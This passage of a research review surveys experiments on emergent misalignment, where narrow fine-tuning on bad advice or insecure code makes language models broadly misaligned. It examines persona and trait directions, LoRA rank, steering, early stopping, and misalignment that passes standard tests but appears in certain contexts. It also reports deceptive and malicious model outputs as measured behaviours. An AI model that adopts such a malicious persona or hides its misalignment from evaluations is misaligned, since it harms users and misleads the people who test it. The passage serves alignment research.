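The strongest evidence comes from Nadaf's interventions. In the main experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on narrow bad advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations at every step. In another experiment, Nadaf removed the subspace from the weight gradient during training, and in a third, from the model's activations after training.

| What Nadaf removed the subspace from | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
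|---|---|---|
| Activations, throughout training | 0.0% | 27.7% with nothing removed, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Weight gradient, throughout training | 26.6% | 26.7% with nothing removed |
| Activations, after normal training | 36% fewer | 1.6% more with a random subspace removed |

Adding the subspace to the original model had the opposite effect. As Nadaf increased the dose, misaligned answers rose from zero to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, with at least 98% of answers still coherent. A random vector of the same length had no effect at any of these doses. Nadaf had fixed the subspace beforehand, so bad training could not have created it.

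The main experiment is hard to interpret because removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. The model's score for the trained behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. Giving reckless advice on one subject may already be an expression of the persona, in which case amplification predicts this result. But the removal may instead have left the model unable to represent any bad character, which would block bad training regardless of how that training normally works. Nadaf did not run the test that would distinguish these possibilities.

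The random comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a random subspace probably carries much less of the model's activity than the persona subspace. Nadaf addressed the worry that the persona directions overlap with the direction for the assistant character. Misalignment still fell to zero when that overlap was taken out of the removed subspace. Nadaf also reports that *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reduced misalignment with the same operation in models of two other sizes.

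The smaller effect after normal training suggests that the subspace is only part of the mechanism. Soligo and colleagues had removed nearly all the misalignment from a version of the same model by using a direction taken from the misaligned model. The comparison is rough because the experiments differ in several ways. But training may well strengthen the existing directions and also use others, which a subspace chosen beforehand would miss.

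The gradient experiment stopped the weights from writing directly into the subspace, but this made no difference. That fits the puzzling finding that the rank-one adapter's write vector hardly overlaps with the main misalignment direction. In both cases, training seems to write to other directions, and later layers turn this into a change along the trait directions. Nadaf also tried deleting the persona directions from the weights of misaligned models. In one attempt, the deleted part was only 0.3% of the total weight change, and deleting it did not reduce misalignment.

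Nadaf interprets the subspace as the model's representation of who is writing. If that is right, bad advice on several subjects should be stronger evidence of a bad author than the same amount on one subject. Training on a fixed amount of bad data spread over four domains made the misaligned answers more probable than adding together four separately trained adapters did. But the result reversed when the measure also included the aligned answers, and the answers the model generated were not reliably worse than after training on one domain.

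The results also all come from one 14-billion-weight model that Nadaf fine-tuned with LoRA. When Nadaf trained this model on code, the insecure versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational versions 4.5% to 8.0%. Betley and colleagues found the opposite in GPT-4o, so Nadaf's experiment can't explain why intent mattered there. The model had also already been through instruction training, which could have built or sharpened the subspace. The OLMo results make an origin in pretraining plausible, but they come from a different model and a different way of finding directions. Repeating Nadaf's extraction on the base version of Qwen2.5-14B would take little compute and could show whether the subspace was there before instruction training.

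### One direction or several?

Soligo and colleagues found similar directions in models trained on different kinds of bad advice. Li and colleagues tested whether this holds for data in other formats, using Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. The aesthetic data in the table consist of unpopular preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these preferences can also cause emergent misalignment.

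| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine between misalignment directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

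The format of the training data affects the direction at least as much as the subject does. Li and colleagues removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time before any removal. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. They conclude that no single misalignment direction works for all such models.

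This is strong evidence against a universal direction, but it doesn't rule out a shared component. The rank-one adapter's write vector barely overlapped with the main direction either, yet deleting that overlap reduced misalignment. Directions from models trained on code probably also contain a lot that concerns code rather than malice. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature rose after training on insecure code and after training on bad advice, although the insecure-code model had the most unusual pattern of features overall.

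It is harder to explain why removing a nearly perpendicular direction more than tripled the misalignment. One possibility is that the direction also carries something that restrains the model. *Intrinsic Guardrails*, by Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, reports a similar effect. They mapped directions for standard personality traits, such as the Big Five, and for traits such as evil and flattery. The arrangement of these directions was very similar in aligned models and their misaligned versions, so harmful fine-tuning had not overwritten it. Removing the "evil" direction, or a more general one for social good and bad, raised misalignment above 40%, and strengthening them brought it below 3%.

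This seems to contradict Nadaf, who reduced misalignment by removing persona directions, but the two results may be compatible if a model uses the same direction both to behave badly and to recognise bad behaviour. Removing it during training could then prevent the model from learning a bad character, while removing it afterwards could take away a safeguard. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it doesn't account for the modest improvement Nadaf also saw after removing the subspace from a finished model.

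The effects of a trait direction might also depend on the input. Li and colleagues compared models trained on insecure code with models instructed to be evil. In the trained models, malice again fell with distance from the training data. In the instructed models, the correlation between malice and distance ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across models. Training on insecure code therefore doesn't just make a model evil on every input, but it could still work through a trait direction if the training data determine which inputs activate it.

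In some cases, narrow training seems to amplify a specific habit that spreads only to similar questions, and there may be no general malice involved. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless examples that would be harmful in another setting. After training on a dataset about choosing farm animals by sex for breeding, four models gave misaligned answers to 29% to 51% of questions about gender equality between people, compared with at most 3.4% before. On the usual questions for emergent misalignment, the rate stayed below 2%. The team traced the behaviour to a single vector for each domain. They also found that, even before fine-tuning, questions about people had activations similar to those for the training questions.

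In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues propose an explanation that doesn't depend on the model adopting a character. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Training that strengthens one feature also strengthens similar features, in proportion to their similarity, and some of these may be harmful. On this account, narrow training still acts through existing directions, but several change together because they are close, without any inference about who is speaking. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment, though Nadaf objects that its measurements lacked a baseline and that it ran no interventions with matched controls.

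Misaligned models with the same overall misalignment rate can also misbehave in different ways. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, flattery, discrimination and abusive language. They scored each change as a share of the largest increase possible, so 1 means that the model now always shows the behaviour. The usual misalignment rate, measured on eight questions, tracked the average change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but left about 40% of the variation in the models' profiles across the eight behaviours unexplained. When two models had identical rates, their largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what sampling noise would produce. Deception was the largest source of these differences.

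Strengthening the same direction in two models could have different effects because the models already differed. The OpenAI team avoided this problem by strengthening different features in the same model. In GPT-4o, strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while strengthening a feature for sarcasm did increase factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models had a behaviour profile that matched the effects of any one feature. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice, and they also showed more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction. At least in GPT-4o, then, narrow training seems to strengthen a mixture of existing directions, and the mixture depends on the data.

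## Does low rank cause the broad effect, and when does training stay narrow?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that narrow bad data can have broad effects without low rank, although low rank made a broad effect more likely in at least one model. Low rank was a possible cause because most of the experiments that linked emergent misalignment to existing trait directions used LoRA. An adapter with one read-write pair may have no room to learn "write insecure code, but change nothing else", and a general shift towards malice may be the best it can do. If low rank were the cause, training that can change every weight should stay narrow. The 2025 and 2026 experiments also suggest that, more generally, training rarely stays narrow because narrow solutions tend to fit the bad data less well.

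### Insecure code at different ranks

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the original insecure-code dataset with either LoRA or full fine-tuning, then asked it the usual eight questions unrelated to code. They divided the number of misaligned answers by the number of all answers, including incoherent ones, which gives lower rates than dividing by coherent answers alone.

With a rank-32 adapter, the instruction-tuned version gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time. After full fine-tuning on the same data the rate was 0.3%, which was not clearly different from the rate after training on secure code. The base version showed the same contrast, with 1.8% for LoRA and 0.1% for full fine-tuning, and the result held across four random seeds. Drake and Eberstadt also varied the rank, with one training run for each:

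| LoRA rank | Misaligned share of all answers | Misaligned share of coherent prose answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Among coherent prose answers alone, misalignment still fell as rank increased. The trend therefore isn't explained by the tendency of models trained on code to answer ordinary questions in code, which leaves fewer prose answers that could be malicious. The figures are somewhat noisy (the two rates for rank 32 are 3.4% and 5.1%), but the drop from rank 1 to rank 64 is much larger than that difference.

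The activations followed a similar pattern. Drake and Eberstadt computed a trait direction in the usual way and compared it with the average change in activations after fine-tuning. The cosine similarity was +0.17 at rank 1, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 after full fine-tuning. Since no LoRA rank produced a negative value, they argue that full fine-tuning is a different operation from high-rank LoRA, which fits the earlier evidence that the two methods change weights differently. But full fine-tuning on secure code moved the activations against the trait direction by about the same amount, so the insecure code does not explain the reversal.

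The pattern also depends on model size. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Limiting the update to rank one therefore doesn't produce broad misalignment by itself, even within one model family and with identical data.

### When more capacity doesn't keep training narrow

Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice instead of insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B misaligned in about 22% of its answers and Qwen2.5-7B in about 24%. After fine-tuning on good medical advice, the larger model's rate was 1% or less. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest read-write pairs of the larger model's update, misalignment rose steadily with the number of pairs they kept and levelled off near the rate for the full update. In this case, the broad effect came from an update spread over many dimensions.

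Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect of rank in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They trained four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on data that included bad medical advice and insecure code, and average misalignment rose from 7% at rank 4 to 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128. All 24 runs of full fine-tuning on risky financial advice or subtly wrong professional advice ended with misalignment between 17% and 37%. LoRA and full fine-tuning moved the activations in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.91 in a space of seven traits.

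The low-rank adapters may simply have learned less of the data. Nghiem and colleagues used only 1,000 examples per run and adapted only the query and value matrices, which limits what LoRA can learn. On this reading, misalignment increases with how well the model has learned the bad advice, and low rank matters only when it limits that learning.

Results from GPT-4o are harder to reconcile with the view that capacity keeps training narrow. OpenAI's researchers found that full fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, although the same method and data had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-32B. The studies differ in too many ways to tell why the results differed. Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation of emergent misalignment is based on its own mix of data, models and training settings, which makes the explanations difficult to test against one another.

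### Malice as a shortcut

Drake and Eberstadt propose that how far the effect spreads depends on both the capacity of the training method and how close the training data are to broad misalignment in the model's representations. They think insecure code is far from it in Qwen2.5-32B. A low-rank adapter can't easily build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so training amplifies the existing trait direction, which makes such code a little more likely. With more capacity, training can build the separate mechanism instead. Bad medical advice is closer to broad misalignment, so fitting it has broad effects whatever the capacity.

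To test the shortcut, they added small amounts of the trait direction to the model's activations and measured how the loss on the training data changed. Before training, the loss on insecure code fell with a slope of −0.52, while a random direction had almost no effect. After full fine-tuning the slope was only −0.004, so the direction no longer helped. For models fully fine-tuned on bad advice, the size of the slope followed the amount of misalignment:

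| Training data | How explicit the harm is (0–100) | Size of slope after training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Medical advice | 48 | 0.150 | 21.7% |
| Financial advice | 53 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Extreme sports | 66 | 0.106 | 6.4% |

The ranking doesn't match how openly harmful the data are, since the sports advice is the most explicit but had the weakest effect of the three kinds of advice. With only four datasets and one run each, though, any ranking is weakly supported. The slope for bad advice was measured after training, when the model was already misaligned, so it may be as much a result of the misalignment as a cause.

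Drake and Eberstadt ruled out some simpler explanations for why full fine-tuning on code didn't cause misalignment. Penalising large weight changes didn't produce misalignment, so the size of the update was not what prevented it. The misalignment rate also never exceeded 0.75% across eight checkpoints, so training did not pass through a misaligned phase that it later corrected.

Their evidence for a separate narrow mechanism is weaker. At the end of full fine-tuning, the model trained on insecure code wrote insecure code 10.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the one trained on secure code. Its code also averaged only slightly lower on security, with a score of 32 compared with 37. The model trained on insecure code may have avoided broad misalignment partly because it had learned little that was specific to insecure code.

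The shortcut wasn't very specific either. Adding the trait direction before training also lowered the loss on secure code, with a slope of −0.37, yet LoRA training on secure code didn't move the model along that direction. Drake and Eberstadt acknowledge that their direct measure of distance barely separates medical advice from code. They suggest that code may lie closer to malice in GPT-4o, which would explain the result there, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure this. Without a reliable measure of distance, the account is compatible with almost any result for a new model.

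### Steering away from malice during training

Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice while steering its activations away from the trait direction. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% without steering to about 50% with it, and the increase appeared with all three random seeds. Steering should have reduced misalignment if misalignment were just the sum of the pushes along that direction. Steering along random directions gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%, slightly below the rate without steering.

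Their explanation is that training compensates for the steering. Suppose that fitting the bad advice requires a shift of +2 along the trait direction. If the steering contributes −3, the weight changes have to contribute +5, and that +5 remains when the steering is removed.

This result counts against the idea that a developer can prevent misalignment by pushing against the trait, but it supports the claim that training on bad advice uses the trait direction. If the direction had no role in fitting the data, compensating for the push would not have helped fit it. Nadaf's experiment, in which blocking a persona subspace throughout training prevented misalignment, is compatible with this result. Removing a component sets it to zero whatever the weights contribute, so the weights can't compensate as they can for a fixed push.

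Drake and Eberstadt also removed the trait direction from Qwen2.5-32B while training it on insecure code with LoRA. Afterwards, 2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. They conclude that working against the direction helps with insecure code but can backfire with openly bad advice. They may be right, but the different results could also come from how they ran the experiments. They removed the direction in the code experiment but subtracted a fixed amount of it in the medical advice experiment, and the two experiments also used different model sizes and training methods.

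In a further test, steering the 7-billion-weight model towards the trait while training it on code caused no more misalignment than steering it along a random direction. Drake and Eberstadt take this as a sign that pushing a model along one direction during training can't install broad misalignment. But compensation would lead to the same result, because when the steering already supplies the shift, training needs to change the weights less to produce it.

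### Erosion tested against amplification

Erosion would move the activations back towards those of the base model, while amplification would shift them along a trait direction. Drake and Eberstadt measured both changes in the same models. For erosion, they used the average difference in activations between the instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen2.5-32B. This direction was almost perpendicular to the trait direction, so a model could move along one without moving along the other.

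All four models that started from the instruction-tuned version drifted back towards the base model to a similar degree, with cosines between −0.75 and −0.80. They differed in how they moved along the trait direction:

| Training | Cosine with the trait direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, LoRA | +0.11 | 3.4% |
| Secure code, LoRA | 0.00 | about 0.1% |
| Insecure code, full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 0.3% |
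| Secure code, full fine-tuning | −0.05 | about 0.2% |

Only the model that moved along the trait direction became noticeably misaligned. The base model also moved along the trait direction and became misaligned after LoRA training on insecure code, while drifting slightly towards the instruction-tuned version instead of away from it.

This is good evidence that drifting back towards the base model isn't enough to cause emergent misalignment. It is less clear that the drift measures the loss of safety training. The instruction-tuned version differs from the base model in many other ways, such as how it formats a conversation. Drake and Eberstadt trained every model on plain text without the usual chat markers, so some of the drift may just be the model losing its chat habits. They also derived the trait direction from models misaligned by LoRA, so we would expect the misaligned LoRA models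 to lie along it.

Interventions on the trait direction strengthen the case for amplification. Removing the direction from the model trained on bad medical advice lowered misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Adding a trait direction from one misaligned model to a second model that shared only its pretraining gave a misalignment rate of 2.8%, compared with 1.1% for random directions. This second effect is small, but the model receiving the direction had never trained on insecure code.

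Schreiber and Goldstein found that, among their models, those that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment during training on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60. They regard this as evidence for erosion but acknowledge that it could reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. A model with a higher starting score can also lose more, whatever the cause.

Results from Nghiem and colleagues suggest that neither account can rely on a single direction. They tracked seven traits and found that fine-tuning moved activations mostly along one axis, towards less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. In Llama and Gemma models, harmless training on mathematics moved the activations along nearly the same axis as training on bad medical advice, though not as far. Distance along the axis wasn't a reliable sign of misalignment. Two Llama models, one trained on insecure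 code and the other on subtly wrong professional advice, moved equally far, but misalignment was 4% in the first and 29% in the second. The full profile of seven traits did distinguish the two models.

### Forcing a model to stay narrow

In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues made the missing comparison between a broad solution and a narrow one. For the narrow one, they tried to train a model that gave bad medical advice but was otherwise unchanged.

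This was harder than they expected. After ordinary training on 6,000 examples, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. The team then mixed in good advice on other subjects, but the model became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad. General misalignment disappeared when good examples outnumbered bad ones by twelve to one, but at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

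The method that worked was to penalise changes on other subjects directly. The team minimised

loss on bad medical advice + λ × (change in predictions on other subjects)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the new model's predictions match the original's and grows as they diverge. The examples from other subjects closely resembled the medical ones in structure and included both good and bad answers. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

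The team found a narrow solution with a rank-32 adapter, with a rank-one adapter, and with a single vector added to the activations at one layer. So neither limiting the update to rank one nor adding the same vector on every input forces the effect to be broad, as the earlier experiment with a trigger also suggested.

They then compared the narrow and broad solutions. To measure efficiency, they scaled each update up and down and recorded the loss on the medical data at each size. The broad solution reached a lower loss, usually with a smaller update. To measure stability, they mixed random noise into each update, and the narrow solution's loss rose faster. Finally, when they continued training a narrow model without the penalty, it drifted back to the broad solution and became generally misaligned.

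Part of this result was inevitable, because a penalty can't lower the best loss that training could reach without it. The narrow solution could at most have tied with the broad one. The penalty also discouraged every change on other subjects, including harmless changes of style, so the gap may overstate how much confining the malice raises the loss. The size of the updates is more informative. So is the return to the broad solution, because training without the penalty could have found some other narrow solution with a lower loss.

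The comparison supports the premise missing from the pre-2025 argument, that fine-tuning can shift a general trait more easily than it can teach a response confined to one topic. But it covers only bad medical advice in one model, and results from Qwen2.5-32B suggest that training on insecure code may have different effects.

### Why would a malicious model give better bad advice?

When the team presented these results, one reader could easily believe that "be malicious" is a simpler rule than "be malicious about medicine", but was puzzled that it would also fit the medical data better, since both rules call for the same answers to medical questions.

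One reply was that the narrow rule needs a gate, some internal signal that the topic is medical, and that the gate will sometimes fail. The training loss punishes such failures heavily, because it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. Suppose a generally malicious model always gives the bad-advice token a probability of 0.5. A model with a gate gives it 0.6 when the gate opens, but only 0.001 when it fails to open:

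| Model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Always malicious | 0.69 |
| Gate fails on 1% of medical questions | 0.57 |
| Gate fails on 5% of medical questions | 0.83 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a model can do better on most examples and still have a higher average loss. With these numbers, the gate has to work on about 97% of medical questions to be worthwhile.

The reader doubted that the gate would fail so often, because language models are very good at recognising medical questions. A gate that opened whenever there was any doubt might spread bad advice to questions about diet or exercise, but it wouldn't lead a model to invite Hitler to dinner. This is a serious objection, and nobody in the discussion had measured how often such gates fail. The team offered the idea as a possible explanation they had yet to test.

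The reader suggested that training reaches a good version of a simple rule sooner than a good version of a complicated one. Another commenter made the related point that a change of personality can shift the output in the same way for every input, but a conditional rule requires the model to learn which inputs call for which outputs. This fits the earlier toy example, in which training on medical prompts alone never produced the narrow solution.

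The same commenter thought the way the team made the data might explain the result. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice in response to a short instruction asking for subtle harm, so a model could fit the data by learning something equivalent to that instruction. Zhang and colleagues have since tested human-written data by training models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a question-and-answer site. The downvoted answers made models broadly misaligned, so a hidden instruction isn't necessary for broad misalignment. But the upvoted answers also caused some misalignment, which suggests that bad content was not the only cause.

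### Stopping early, and misalignment that stays hidden

Training can also stay narrow if it ends soon enough. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints while training models on insecure code, then looked for the last checkpoint at which each model was no more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. In the seven runs that eventually showed emergent misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the task on average by that point. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, had learned at least 93% of it after 8 of 40 steps. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't save checkpoints of GPT-4o, but reducing its learning rate to 3% of the original removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all the coding behaviour.

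Stopping early worked less well for medical data, where it avoided the broad effect in 67% of cases. The method also relies on failing to find a statistically significant difference, which is weaker than showing there is none. The results therefore only partly answer Betley and colleagues' doubts about early stopping.

If a fixed share of each training step spilled over to other topics, broad misalignment should grow alongside the new skill, but it appears later. One possible reason for the delay is that malicious answers are extremely unlikely at the start. If an answer with a probability of one in a million becomes a hundred times more likely, its probability is still only one in ten thousand, and a test with a few hundred answers would miss it.

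Other ways of keeping training narrow may only hide the broad effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three of them: diluting the bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation, which adds a training prompt that requests or excuses the bad behaviour. After any of the three, a model can pass the standard tests but remain broadly misaligned in certain contexts. Turner, Soligo and colleagues found something similar when their penalty was too weak. Their model gave no misaligned answers at first, but became generally misaligned when they made its learned update larger.

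In one of their better results, Drake and Eberstadt told Qwen2.5-32B during LoRA training on insecure code that the code was for a legitimate security exercise. Misaligned answers to the eight standard questions fell from 4.75% to zero, and the model also wrote less insecure code. But those questions can't rule out misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.

### Well-learned tasks spread further

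How far misalignment spreads may also depend on how well the model already performs the task. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the subject of a prompt, such as medicine or finance, from the task it sets, such as giving advice or writing a summary. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on harmful answers for one combination of subject and task at a time. Misalignment spread easily to other subjects but less easily to other tasks. A model trained on harmful tutoring in one subject also gave harmful tutoring in the others, but was less affected when asked to write a critique.

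To study difficulty, they pretrained a small model from scratch on artificial data. Each prompt was a sequence of steps, and each task had two possible rules for choosing which steps to repeat, such as the last step or the first. They trained the model to follow one rule in every subject, then retrained it on the other rule in a single subject and measured how far the new rule spread. Across six tasks, the new rule spread further when the model had been more accurate on the original rule.

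Harder tasks might also be harder to retrain, so there would be less change to spread to other subjects. Askin and colleagues allowed for this by dividing the effect in other subjects by the effect in the trained one, which weakened the pattern but didn't eliminate it. They suggest that a model performs a well-learned task with the same computation in every subject, so changing that computation in one subject changes it in all of them. A poorly learned task may depend on separate computations for each subject.

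This fits the research on circuits, where models reused existing components most clearly for tasks they already did well. It also shows that narrow training can have broad effects without any malicious character, because neither rule is worse than the other. But six tasks in one small model can't show how much this matters for real misalignment.

Pretraining data also affected how far the effects of fine-tuning spread to other subjects. In a second set of artificial data, raising the share of pretraining examples that followed the alternative rule from 32.5% to 100% increased the spread from about 7% to 15% for the hardest task. For the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%. If language models behave similarly, the amount of bad behaviour in pretraining data may affect how far the effects of later bad training spread, mainly for skills the model has not mastered.

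### Does fine-tuning damage the model's characters?

The accounts so far assume that fine-tuning changes which character the assistant plays but not the model's ability to represent characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that training on bad data also damages that ability, making characters cruder and less distinct.

They asked models to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and to rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5. Each character rated each statement ten times. GPT-4o gave an extreme rating (0 or 5) 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code, and 73% after training on insecure code. The other three models also moved towards the extremes after training on insecure code.

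The characters' answers also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente measured consistency as the inverse of the spread in repeated answers. It fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, meaning the spread roughly quadrupled. It also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning on code of any kind. Scores on a broad knowledge test showed no clear decline, so the models had not become generally incompetent.

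To look for the damage inside Qwen3-235B, they recorded its activations for 1,000 characters and calculated

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. If the characters differ equally along ten directions, the ratio is 10, and if they differ along only one, it is 1. Moving every character the same distance towards malice wouldn't change it. In the last layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, and about 7 percentage points of that drop went beyond the effect of secure code. Averaged over all layers, though, the extra drop was only half a percentage point.

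The models' moral ratings are also evidence against the idea that training simply switches them to a malicious character. The original models rated care and fairness low when told to play a toxic character, but the models trained on insecure code mostly still rated them high when answering as themselves. Li and colleagues similarly found that training on bad data affects a model differently from telling it to be evil.

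The evidence for damage is still fairly weak. Differences between characters increased much less after training on bad advice than after training on insecure code, and the increase from bad advice was often within the margin of error. Costa and Vicente also did not intervene to test whether the damage causes misalignment, so it may be a side effect. They present it as something that can happen alongside a shift in the assistant's character. If it does contribute, part of the broad effect comes from fine-tuning degrading a mechanism that every character depends on. The view of fine-tuning as a small change to intact mechanisms gave little reason to expect this.
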